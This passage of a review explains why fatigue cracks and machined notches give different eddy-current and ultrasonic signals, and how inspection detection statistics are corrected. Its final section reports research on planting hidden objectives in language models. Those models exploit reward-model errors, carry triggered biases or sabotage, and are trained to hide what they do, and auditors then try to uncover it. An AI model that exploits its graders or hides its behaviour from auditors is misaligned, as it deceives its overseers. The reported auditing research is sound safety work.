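Piotrowski and Bode think the natural cracks' signals probably varied so widely because such cracks grow in many ways. Several cracks can spread from one rivet hole in a starburst. A crack can start at the hole or on the surface where two sheets meet, and can tunnel beneath the thin protective cladding on the sheet. Two cracks of the same length can therefore interrupt the currents by different amounts.

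The manufactured cracks were real fatigue cracks, but they varied as little as notches. Piotrowski and Bode attribute this to controlled fabrication. A starter notch determines where the crack begins, and the testing machine applies the same kind of load every time. Cracks in an aircraft grow under much less uniform conditions. Replacing notches with laboratory cracks may therefore correct the average signal without reproducing the variation among cracks in aircraft.

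Some of the variation may come from the joints rather than the cracks. Thompson and colleagues list many differences between fastener sites, including the fit of the fastener, the gaps and sealant between layers, and the distance to neighbouring fasteners and edges. These probably vary more in an old fuselage than in a set of laboratory joints. Comparing natural and manufactured cracks in identical joints would help separate the two causes.

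Piotrowski and Bode still concluded that notches can imitate natural flaws reasonably well in certain situations. The pencil-probe result supports this, at least for the average crack.

### Welds and bolt holes

Results for stainless steel welds were also mixed. *Sizing of fatigue cracks using different eddy current techniques and simulation* (Lahdenperä, 2015) compared three laboratory cracks with a notch 5 millimetres deep and 12 millimetres long. The cracks were 5.0 to 6.2 millimetres deep and 13 to 14 millimetres long. One had grown through repeated heating and cooling, and its opening was about 60 micrometres wide. The other two had grown under mechanical loading. Their makers had welded them into the test piece and then hammered the area to close them, which left openings about 2 and 3.5 micrometres wide.

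The notch was slightly smaller than the cracks, but it gave a stronger signal than any of them with two large probes and a crossed-coil differential probe. With a small absolute probe at 100 kilohertz, the notch's signal only equalled the signal from one of the mechanical cracks.

Lahdenperä then estimated the cracks' depths from calibration curves based on notches, and broke the cracks open to check. The estimates for the two tight cracks were 20 to 23% too shallow, while the estimate for the thermal crack was good. Lahdenperä suggests that the tight cracks gave weak signals because they were narrow, and that five side branches may have strengthened the thermal crack's signal. If so, the thermal crack's estimate may have been good by coincidence, because the branches made up for the crack's narrowness.

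The difference between notches and cracks may not explain all of the error, because the same method also overestimated the depth of the notch in the weld by 18%. Lahdenperä had made the calibration curves on plain plate, and the weld metal may have been more magnetic. Calibrating on a notch in different metal can therefore cause an error almost as large as the one for the tight cracks.

A Canadian trial on bolt holes shows how much the part surrounding a flaw may affect detection. *Generic Bolt Hole Eddy Current Testing Probability of Detection Study* (Mandache, 2007) describes 1,434 small aluminium specimens, of which 306 contained laboratory fatigue cracks, 180 contained EDM notches and 948 had no flaw. The trial estimated the upper 95% confidence limit on the a90, the flaw size detected 90% of the time. This limit averaged between 0.30 and 0.63 millimetres for the four arrangements of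 flaws in the specimens. In actual aircraft parts it averaged 2.59 millimetres, roughly four to nine times as large.

Mandache's figures combine cracks and notches, so they do not give a ratio between the two. The aircraft parts contained only planted flaws (notches and cracks made by overloading the metal) because no parts with fatigue cracks were available. The much poorer result in these parts suggests that a simple specimen can make an inspection look better than it is, even when the flaws in the real part are planted too, but it is not evidence that natural cracks are harder to find.

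### When the crack gives the stronger signal

Ross and Lord (1992), in *Eddy Current Crack Signals in Small Diameter Tubing*, point out that much of the earlier research used a probe over a flat block. Inside stainless steel tubes, Ross found that fatigue cracks only about 0.013 millimetres wide consistently gave larger signals than notches 0.165 millimetres wide. In one comparison, a crack 14.3 millimetres long gave a larger signal than a notch 15.9 millimetres long. Ross explained that the cracks wandered from side to side across a band about 0.2 millimetres wide, so the currents had to cross parts of them. An earlier comparison with a notch 0.2 millimetres wide had shown almost equal signals.

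Whether a crack or a notch gives the stronger signal can also depend on which part of the signal the inspector reads. In the MAPOD Working Group's *Minutes Model-Assisted POD Working Group Meeting* (2006), participants said that cracks often give stronger signals than notches in routine inspections of aluminium structures. They suggested that this is because inspectors there read only the part of the signal that lift-off does not affect. Inspectors of engine parts often cannot separate out lift-off, so they read the signal's full magnitude. Participants said the notch always gives the larger signal by that measure.

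The minutes record these remarks as discussion, not as agreed findings, and the measurements fit them only partly. Ross's winding cracks are an exception to the claim about magnitude. In the Boeing 727 study, three of the four techniques gave weaker signals for natural cracks, although the structure was aluminium. The participants' other observation, that a notch imitates a large crack better than a small one, agrees with Smith's curves.

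The same minutes summarise two papers from 1991 that were more favourable to notches. Hagemaier, Collingwood and Nguyen scanned cracks and notches in an aluminium alloy and found good agreement between the two as long as the notches were narrow enough. Ratz, of Boeing, accepted that cracks and notches give different signals but argued that calibrating on notches would not cause inspectors to miss a crack they were required to find. Ratz's argument is about whether an inspection is sensitive enough for its purpose, so it can be right even where a notch gives a poor estimate of a crack's size.

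Ultrasonic results also depend on the inspection. Operators needed extra amplification for fatigue cracks in Birchak and Gardner's work. But the MAPOD Working Group's *Minutes Model-Assisted POD Working Group Meeting* (2005) report that cracks and notches gave similar responses in Lindgren's studies with a rotating ultrasonic scanner on lap joints of the B-1 bomber. Changing the technique can change the size of the difference and, at least with eddy currents, which flaw gives the stronger signal. An engineer who uses a knockdown factor therefore needs one measured with the same kind of probe, frequency and signal reading as the inspection.

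## What does the difference do to a claimed detection rate, and how do engineers correct it?

An inspector misses a crack when its signal falls below the level that triggers an alarm. How often this happens depends on the crack's size, the average signal for that size and the scatter around the average. The Department of Defense's handbook gives a formula for the probability of detection based on these quantities. The same formula gives the error when a trial uses notches instead of cracks.

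### The POD formula

Let a be the flaw's size and r its signal. Engineers often take logarithms of both, because large flaws tend to give more scattered signals than small ones and logarithms can even this out. The model is a straight line plus noise:

ln r = b₀ + b₁ ln a + ε

The intercept b₀ sets the overall strength of the signal, and the slope b₁ sets how quickly it grows with size. If b₁ is 1, doubling the size doubles the signal, and if b₁ is 2, doubling the size quadruples it. The noise ε is how far one flaw's signal differs from the average for its size. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s.

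The inspector reports a flaw when ln r is above a threshold t, which happens when ε is greater than t − b₀ − b₁ ln a. The normal distribution is symmetrical, so the probability of this is

POD(a) = Φ((b₀ + b₁ ln a − t)/s) = Φ((ln a − μ)/σ)

where μ = (t − b₀)/b₁ and σ = s/b₁. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.28) is 90%. The POD is therefore a cumulative normal curve in the logarithm of size. Inspectors find half the flaws at size exp(μ), and the a90 is exp(μ + 1.28σ).

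If cracks give a fraction k of the signal of equally large notches, b₀ changes by ln k, a negative number, and the size needed for any given probability of detection is multiplied by (1/k)^(1/b₁). On a logarithmic size scale, the curve moves to the right and keeps its shape. More scatter flattens the curve around its halfway point, which stays where it was.

If cracks give 60% of the notch signal, a90 rises by 67% when the slope b₁ is 1 but by only 29% when b₁ is 2. With the steeper slope, the signal grows faster with crack size, so a slightly larger crack makes up for the weaker signal.

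### An invented example

Suppose that in a trial on notches, b₁ is 1, s is 0.1 and inspectors find half the notches that are 1.00 millimetre long. The a90 is then 1.14 millimetres. Suppose also that real cracks give 60% of the notch signal and have an s of 0.3. Weaker signals and greater scatter have different effects, so the table also shows each one alone.

| Flaws | Half found at | a90 | POD at 1.14 mm | POD at 2 mm |
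|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notches | 1.00 mm | 1.14 mm | 90% | almost 100% |
| Cracks with weaker signals only | 1.67 mm | 1.89 mm | under 0.01% | 97% |
| Cracks with more scatter only | 1.00 mm | 1.47 mm | 67% | 99% |
| Cracks with both | 1.67 mm | 2.45 mm | 10% | 73% |

The notch trial gives a 90% chance of finding a 1.14-millimetre flaw, but inspectors would find only about 10% of real cracks that long. Those few have unusually strong signals, and without the extra scatter in signal strength, inspectors would find almost none. At 2 millimetres the scatter lowers the detection rate, because some cracks that would otherwise be easy to find give unusually weak signals, and missing a larger crack is more dangerous than missing a small one.

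Statistical confidence limits do not protect against this error. Engineers usually quote the a90/95, a cautious estimate of the a90 that, according to the Department of Defense, should exceed the true value in 95% of similar experiments. The added margin allows for chance error from testing a limited number of flaws. Testing a thousand more notches would bring the a90/95 closer to 1.14 millimetres, but the a90 for cracks would still be 2.45 millimetres.

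Harding, Hugo and Bowles show in *Model-Assisted POD for Ultrasonic Detection of Cracks at Fastener Holes* how the error affects an aircraft's maintenance schedule. Engineers time the next inspection by calculating how fast a crack of a90/95 length would grow, so an a90/95 that is too small allows too many flying hours between inspections.

### Applying a knockdown factor

The simplest correction is to multiply the notch signals by a knockdown factor before calculating the POD. In the invented example, a factor of 0.6 raises the a90 from 1.14 to 1.89 millimetres. This is an improvement, but inspectors would still find only 67% of real cracks of that length, because the factor doesn't correct for the small scatter in the notch signals.

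An engineer could choose a harsher factor to allow for the scatter. A factor of 0.46 gives the right a90 of 2.45 millimetres, but the rest of the curve is still wrong. At 3 millimetres, the corrected curve predicts about one miss in 2,000, whereas inspectors would miss one crack in 40. A factor chosen to match one point on the curve can leave a large error at the sizes where a miss matters most.

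Engineers can instead leave the notch signals as they are and make the inspection more sensitive. To find 90% of 1.14-millimetre cracks, the inspector in the example would have to lower the threshold to 46% of its original level, and more background noise would then set off the alarm. In a Department of Defense example with real data, 11% of the noise already exceeds the chosen threshold. Setting an alarm at half a notch's signal involves the same trade-off between finding more cracks and raising more false alarms.

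The handbook lists the changes an engineer should look for when applying a result from one kind of flaw to another, including a shift in the intercept, a change in slope, a relationship that is no longer linear, a change in scatter, and a change in background noise that requires a new threshold. A single knockdown factor corrects only the intercept. The correction for Smith's plates, where the ratio of crack signal to notch signal rose with depth, would also need a change in slope.

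Engineers can check a correction factor against real cracks if they can take a structure apart. The MAPOD Working Group's *MAPOD Minutes November 2007* (2007) mention a British project on cold-worked holes that had lost its original purpose when the wings' owner decided to repair or replace them. The engineers still expected to dismantle a fatigue-tested wing, which would let them compare the POD for its real cracks with a POD based on notches and "a mark-up for closure".

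### Transfer functions

A transfer function uses measurements on several kinds of specimen to estimate how cracks would behave in a structure with too few cracks available to test. The Royal Australian Air Force needed one for the F-111, a 1960s aircraft that no other air force still flew. A wing had failed catastrophically in a fatigue test, and the crack had started at a fastener hole in a place inspectors had not been checking.

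Harding and colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation studied an automated ultrasonic inspection of these holes. The inspection used 45° shear waves at 5 megahertz on a wing skin 5 to 33 millimetres thick. Inspectors could not confirm a suspected crack by removing the fastener and testing the hole with eddy currents. A full trial on representative cracks in wings was not feasible either, so the researchers combined two cheaper sources of evidence.

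The first was a trial on two retired wings, in which technicians looked for more than 100 EDM notches cut into the fastener holes. The preliminary a90 was 0.5 millimetres for notches at the corner of a hole, 1.7 for notches in the middle of its bore and 3.3 for notches near the top of the bore. The results for the last group did not support an a90/95. The a90 thus varied more than sixfold with position, even though every flaw was a notch. The four technicians had only recently trained on the system, so experienced ones might have done better.

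The second source was a set of laboratory specimens, some with notches and others with fatigue cracks grown under loads like those in service. Corner cracks returned weaker echoes than corner notches. A significant cause was closure, which happens when metal around a loaded hole stretches permanently and afterwards presses the crack shut.

Harding and Hugo (2007), in *Overview of DSTO work in POD Modelling and Statistical Analysis Methods*, give the rule for combining the results:

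cracks in wings = cracks in specimens + notches in wings − notches in specimens

Engineers apply the rule separately to the intercept b₀, the slope b₁ and the variance s². The notches in the specimens are the baseline, and subtracting it from each of the other two terms leaves the effect of a crack instead of a notch and the effect of a wing instead of a specimen. The rule uses s² because independent sources of scatter add as variances, not as standard deviations.

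Suppose the notches and cracks in the invented example were in laboratory specimens, and that notches in a wing give 80% of the signal of notches in specimens, with s equal to 0.2 and b₁ still 1. Cracks in the wing should then give 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the baseline signal. Their variance should be 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.12, which makes s about 0.35. The predicted a90 is 3.25 millimetres, nearly three times the figure from the original notch trial.

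This prediction depends on the assumption that replacing a notch with a crack has the same effect in a wing as in a specimen. Crack closure could make this assumption false, because the stress around a hole in a wing may differ from the stress in a small block. Harding and Hugo had some evidence from a full-scale, fatigue-tested wing, which inspectors examined with and without a load that pulled the cracks open. The inspectors detected smaller cracks clearly only under load, but detected larger cracks equally well with or without it. Harding and Hugo considered these results consistent with the laboratory ones, although they were still waiting for measurements of the cracks' true sizes.

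If closure hides small cracks more than large ones, it changes the slope as well as the intercept. A transfer function can account for this if the laboratory cracks close the same way as those in the wing.

Harding and Hugo also let the threshold vary, because technicians do not all apply the same standard when recognising a crack in an image. If the threshold is normally distributed on the logarithmic scale with standard deviation s_t, s in the POD formula becomes √(s² + s_t²). Variation in judgement therefore flattens the curve, as variation between cracks does.

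The term for cracks in specimens includes the scatter of the laboratory cracks. If that scatter is smaller than that of natural cracks, as it was in the Boeing 727 study, the predicted curve will be too steep.

A proper test of the method requires natural cracks, although the method was designed to work without them. In *Transfer function model-assisted probability of detection for lap joint multi site damage*, Bode, Newcomer and Fitchett (2012) used natural cracks in real aeroplane lap joints. Four inspectors examined these and three other sets of specimens with an ultrasonic array. The researchers used the other three sets to predict the POD curves for the in-service cracks, then compared the predictions with the inspectors' actual curves.

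### Filling the gaps with a physical model

Calculation can replace some of the measurements. A Department of Defense handbook describes an ultrasonic trial on holes drilled in engine alloys, where echoes from the metal's grains make small flaws hard to detect. This noise varies with alloy and grain size, so the engineers ran the trial once and used physical models to extend the result to the other cases. For an engine maker facing unexpected cracks in service, the handbook describes a method much like the Australian one. It combines laboratory comparisons of cracks and notches with a POD trial on notches in the actual engine geometry.

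A more recent study, *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection of Cracks Under Fastener Head*, combined notches, fatigue cracks, physical modelling and machine learning to estimate POD in structures that inspectors do not take apart.

Models also simplify cracks, for example by giving them smooth faces that do not touch. According to Scheirer, Holland and Meeker, current practice requires models accurate enough to replace experimental data, and many are too idealised for that. Their alternative gives a model more weight the better it follows the experimental trends. An idealised model may correctly predict how a signal changes with crack size even if it gets the signal's strength wrong, so it can help estimate b₁ while data from a few real cracks determine b₀. The scatter is harder to get from a model, because someone must first supply realistic variation in the cracks.

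The usual alternative to these methods is much cruder. Harding and colleagues reported that only 1% of the air force's inspection procedures had gone through a representative POD trial. The other 99% relied on an estimated detectable size, with limited consideration of reliability. They argued that modelling would help most by improving these rough estimates, rather than by making trials cheaper.

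### Growing cracks or collecting them

A trial on laboratory-grown cracks avoids the conversion from notches, but engineers must choose how to make the cracks. The Department of Defense recommends growing them over roughly 10,000 to 50,000 load cycles, at a stress too low to deform the specimen measurably. Machining away the starter notch can smear metal over the crack, so technicians often load the specimen again to reopen it.

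The handbook acknowledges that this last step can be controversial. Factory inspectors may examine a part straight after machining, with the smeared metal still in place. The extra loading matters particularly for penetrant inspection, in which a fluorescent liquid seeps into cracks and shows up under ultraviolet light. The liquid enters an opened crack more easily, so the trial may overstate what inspectors can find on the real part.

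Cracks from retired aircraft grew in real service, but the way engineers collect them can bias a trial. If the cracks come from parts that earlier inspections rejected, the collection leaves out every crack that those inspections missed, so detection looks easier than it is. A teardown reduces this problem because engineers examine the whole structure, including places where inspectors reported nothing. However, cutting out a joint may still change the stresses that held a crack closed.

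### What the handbook and the NASA standard state

In clause 4.5.2.6 of its handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, the Department of Defense warns against using notches to judge the response to fatigue cracks. The warning covers both eddy-current inspection and magnetic-particle inspection, in which iron powder gathers at cracks in magnetised steel. The department adds that model-assisted POD "can help account for differences in crack/slot responses". The handbook is guidance that contractors do not have to follow.

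NASA's standard for parts whose fracture could be catastrophic, NASA-STD-5009B (2019), is binding where a NASA contract or programme invokes it. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) quotes its main provisions and traces their history. Inspections "shall detect the initial crack sizes used in the damage tolerance fracture analyses", with 90% probability of detection (POD) at 95% confidence. A table in the standard lists the crack sizes that count as detectable by each ordinary method. Inspectors with the normal certification do not have to prove that they can find cracks of these sizes, so their inspections rely heavily on the table being right.

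Parker and colleagues include notches in definitions they adapted from the standard. These distinguish naturally occurring flaws from "induced" flaws, which engineers produce by loading a part, and "fabricated" flaws, made by methods such as electrical discharge machining. According to the standard's commentary, the table comes mainly from a trial on cracks in "flat, fatigue-cracked 2219-T87 aluminum panels". Using its sizes for complex shapes or other materials "should be done with caution". If an inspection differs significantly from one on flat cracked panels, engineers should verify its "transferability or similarity" with documented evidence.

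The standard gives no method for doing this, so NASA published a separate guidebook on similarity and transfer functions in 2022. According to the commentary, it is also reasonable to apply the sizes to most aerospace alloys, including titanium and stainless steel. This seems generous for eddy currents, which penetrate much further into titanium than into aluminium at the same frequency.

### Etched cracks in NASA's 1973 trial

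The panels in the commentary are from Bishop's 1973 trial. The trial used real fatigue cracks, so the notch problem did not arise, but Parker and colleagues found other reasons to doubt that the results represent ordinary inspections.

The most important is the etching, which preceded every inspection in Bishop's data. About three quarters of the specimens lost 0.05 millimetres of metal to the chemicals, and the rest probably lost about 0.02. NASA's standard requires etching before penetrant inspection, to clear smeared metal from the cracks, but the minimum removal for aluminium is only 0.01 millimetres. The standard does not require etching before radiography, which images the part's interior with X-rays or similar radiation.

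In a companion report on the trial, Rummel and colleagues (1974) inspected cracks before and after etching. Etching improved the eddy-current results and greatly improved the radiographic ones. In 2022, NASA was investigating whether the chemicals had widened the cracks near the surface, removing metal and making the cracks show up better in an image. If so, etching gave real cracks some of the width that makes a notch unrepresentative. The standard's radiographic limit, a crack through 70% of the part's thickness, comes from these etched cracks.

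A 1976 trial of magnetic-particle inspection on steel provides similar evidence. Parker and colleagues reanalysed its data and could not estimate an a90/95 for any inspector on cracks in the machined condition, but they could after technicians had etched the specimens and loaded them heavily. No one inspected the specimens between etching and loading, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from etching.

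The original analysis also overstated the inspectors' performance. A common way to demonstrate 90% POD with 95% confidence is to have an inspector find 29 cracks of the same size without a miss, because an inspector whose true POD is 90% has only a 4.7% chance of doing so (0.9²⁹). Bishop applied the same reasoning to groups of cracks of very different sizes, and credited the inspector with 90% POD at the smallest size in the group. For one eddy-current inspector, the depths in the group ranged from 0.43 to 4.5 millimetres.

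This method can overstate POD when most of the cracks are easy to find. If 27 of the 29 cracks are too large to miss and the other two each have a 50% chance of detection, an inspector has a 25% chance of finding them all. Finding all 29 would then count as evidence of at least 90% POD for a size that the inspector misses half the time.

Parker and colleagues fitted modern POD curves to the same data. The table compares the flaw sizes that 95% of inspectors should be able to detect with 90% POD and 95% confidence.

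| Method | Measure of crack size | Bishop's analysis | NASA's reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy current | Depth | 0.97 mm | 1.45 mm |
| Ultrasonic | Area | 4.6 mm² | 11.9 mm² |
| Radiography | Share of thickness | 70% | 83% |
| Penetrant | Area | 6.2 mm² | 5.6 mm² |

The penetrant figures agree only because Bishop took a square root incorrectly. Done correctly, the same calculation would have given 2.6 square millimetres, less than half the area in the reanalysis.

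NASA engineers had generally believed that 95% of certified inspectors could meet the standard's sizes. In the reanalysis, the estimated share is 50% for radiography and 42 to 45% for ultrasonics. For eddy currents, it is 85% for short, deep cracks and 17% for long, shallow ones. The eddy-current estimates are based on four inspectors, because Parker and colleagues left out a fifth whose results were much worse. Such a small group calls for a wide safety margin, which partly explains the low percentages.

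Changing the threshold or knockdown factor would not fix another problem in the eddy-current data. The statistician Spencer reanalysed the data in 2020 and found signs of misses unrelated to crack size. Spencer suspected that inspectors had skipped some cracks or failed to record them. An inspector who forgets one site in fifty will miss about 2% of even the largest cracks. The ordinary POD formula rises to 100% for large enough flaws, so Spencer also tried curves that level off below 100%.

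Parker and colleagues know of no failure in nearly fifty years of NASA programmes that resulted from using the standard's sizes. This is reassuring about the programmes' safety but is weak evidence about the POD, because an inspection that would miss a crack of that size can lead to a failure only if the part has one.

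## How are hidden objectives planted in language models, and how well do auditors find them?

Etching made the cracks in NASA's trial panels easier to find, so the inspectors' scores depended partly on how technicians had prepared the metal. Researchers prepare a flawed language model by training it, usually with one of three methods. One odd behaviour, adding chocolate to recipes where it does not belong, can illustrate all three.

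### Three ways to plant a behaviour

Supervised finetuning on demonstrations trains a model on conversations in which the assistant already misbehaves. For example, a user might ask for an omelette recipe and get one that includes chocolate. Training makes each word of the answer more probable, given the request and the words before it. Researchers usually produce these conversations by instructing a model to act out the behaviour, and they delete the instruction before training. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) planted sabotage this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. In one of their examples, the assistant deletes a folder of test data while appearing to tidy up a program.

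Synthetic-document finetuning trains a model on text that describes the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. A language model writes thousands of invented news stories, memos and scientific abstracts. In one, a food blogger discusses a fictitious Oxford study which found that AI graders overrate recipes containing chocolate. Enough of these documents will give the trained model false background knowledge, which sometimes changes its behaviour directly and sometimes only prepares it for further training.

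Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request. The chosen omelette recipe contains chocolate and the rejected one does not. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p(c)/p₀(c)) − ln(p(r)/p₀(r))])

Here p(c) and p(r) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected answers, and p₀ gives the same probabilities for the model before training. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Features that both answers share largely cancel out.

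Researchers can also tie a behaviour to a trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in a model that answers medical exam questions, such as recommending aggressive treatment for young patients. In supervised finetuning, they trained the model to recommend aggressive treatment when the patient was young and to give the exam's original answer when the question didn't mention that the patient was young. In DPO, they paired the two answers, marking the aggressive treatment as chosen and the original answer as rejected when the trigger was present, and the reverse when it was absent. Without questions that lacked the trigger, the model might learn to recommend aggressive treatment for everyone.

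### A model that exploits its grader's errors

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes a systematic error, the chatbot can learn behaviour that scores well but users do not want.

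Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, invented 52 reward-model errors. For example, the fictional reward models overrate recipes with chocolate, prefer Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and mark down advice to see a doctor. The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that present these errors as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 errors.

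The resulting model sometimes admitted the reason for its behaviour when asked. To stop this, the researchers included a severe penalty for such admissions among the 47 errors and, during reinforcement learning, also asked the model questions designed to elicit them.

Marks and colleagues wanted their model to have a single objective, doing whatever reward models rate highly, rather than 47 separate habits of exploiting particular errors. They therefore tested whether it also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. They had kept five errors out of the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning, and the model came to exploit these more often too. They also gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model error, such as giving higher ratings to responses with needless blocks of code, and then asked about a different article. The model exploited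 the new error more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models than when it attributed a preference to another group, such as mathematicians. Both effects were much weaker in a version of the model that had not been trained on the synthetic documents.

The tests were needed to establish which answer auditors should give, because without them, an auditor who reported dozens of unrelated habits could have been as correct as one who reported a single objective.

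### Four teams search for the objective

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to explain that one odd behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, came from exploiting errors in the reward model. The team also had to list more than 90% of the 52 errors.

Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and samples of its training data. The largest sample held 4.5 million text sequences, and about 450 of them (0.01%) were synthetic documents about the errors. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

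| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | An internal feature linked to reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

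Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but a member in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the Californian members were awake. The organisers made this person team 1 and the others team 2. Team 1's 1.5 hours is therefore the time of the planned team's fastest member, not a typical time for a team with these tools.

Team 3 started the model's answer with a fake private note ending "I should remember not to mention" and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. But the team had found the documents slightly earlier by searching for Carlos Mendoza, an invented name that the document-writing model had used repeatedly.

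Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Team 3 had not used the weights either, so access to training data probably explains why it did better, although the teams also varied in size and background. Prompts alone could have been enough in principle, because the model could list all 52 errors when asked directly about the Oxford study, but team 4 did not know about the study.

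### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a list that can have a million entries. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active sparse autoencoder features. One of them was most active on the documents about reward-model errors, so the method seemed to reveal knowledge that the model would not disclose. Marks and colleagues then tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and a synthetic document came 20th. The search used a small, unrelated model instead of the one under audit, so team 1's success does not show that the sparse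 autoencoder was necessary.

Examining the model's active features did work in some cases where semantic search failed. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives the example of an omelette recipe that includes chocolate. A semantic search for similar text finds only more recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include one for reward-model errors. Changing the strength of such features also affected how likely the model was to show the behaviour, though sometimes in the opposite direction to that expected.

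In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later had automated agents play the same game and found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning.

Marks and colleagues argue that the objective is a realistic threat, since a model could learn about its graders' errors from ordinary training text. They also gave the first three teams roughly the access a developer would have. But they concede that a real model's objective may never appear explicitly in its training data. In the game, the synthetic documents were next to one another, so a team that found one found several. Finding the objective this way reveals little about the auditing methods, just as finding a notch from the machinist's drawing reveals little about the probe.

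### An open copy that resisted more attacks

Anthropic did not release the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public version from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the later training stages with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each request, they generated six answers, counted the errors each one exploited, and paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest.

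DPO made the model exploit the held-out errors more often, whereas supervised finetuning on the high-scoring answers made it exploit them less often than before. The researchers suggest that their filter missed some examples in which an answer could have exploited a held-out error but did not. Supervised finetuning would teach the model to imitate those answers. In DPO, usually neither answer in a pair exploited the error, so the pair did not teach the model to avoid exploiting it.

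Marks and colleagues had their model write the user's side of a conversation or continue a third-person description of the assistant, which revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Both techniques almost always failed on the copy after it was trained not to confess. A sparse autoencoder that had never processed the synthetic documents still had a feature that activated when the copy exploited an error. Nobody ran a blind game on the copy, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed the feature.

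The researchers call the copy's objective internalised and the threat realistic. The held-out errors support the claim that the objective is internalised. The test with news articles gives that claim little support, because the copy exploited new errors only slightly more when the articles attributed them to reward models, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model with one objective gives little evidence of how it performs in general. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, covers 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most answers, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, need a particular context.

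The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests that had revealed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, then gave it a standing instruction that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the models confessed when questioned. In their account of the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 9% for models trained on demonstrations and 51% for those trained on documents. To train the models to conceal their behaviours, an automated interrogator collected confessions and another model rewrote them to remove the admissions. Half the models then received supervised finetuning on the rewritten answers. The other half received Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO),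 which also makes the original confessions less probable. KTO cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models.

The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. The success rates below come from the revised benchmark, for which the researchers corrected faulty KTO data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

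| Extra tool | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

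In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without it, these tools gave no benefit beyond ordinary chat. Honesty steering changes the target's activations by adding a pattern that should make its answers more honest. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, and two further methods of translating activations into words.

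The 58% average combines very different success rates for the planting methods. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. For the average to be 58%, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the demonstration-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar documents when asked to continue a text.

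White-box tools helped mainly on the easier targets. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with KTO training, white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for demonstration-trained ones.

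Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools made the investigator less successful, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

### When the evidence is there but the agent fails

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without involving the investigator, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check did not always help the investigator in an audit. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

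Sometimes the investigator did not use the tool enough; for example, it never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Summaries of test conversations raised its success at finding one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But its success at finding another, withholding information to protect animals, fell from 60 runs to 37.

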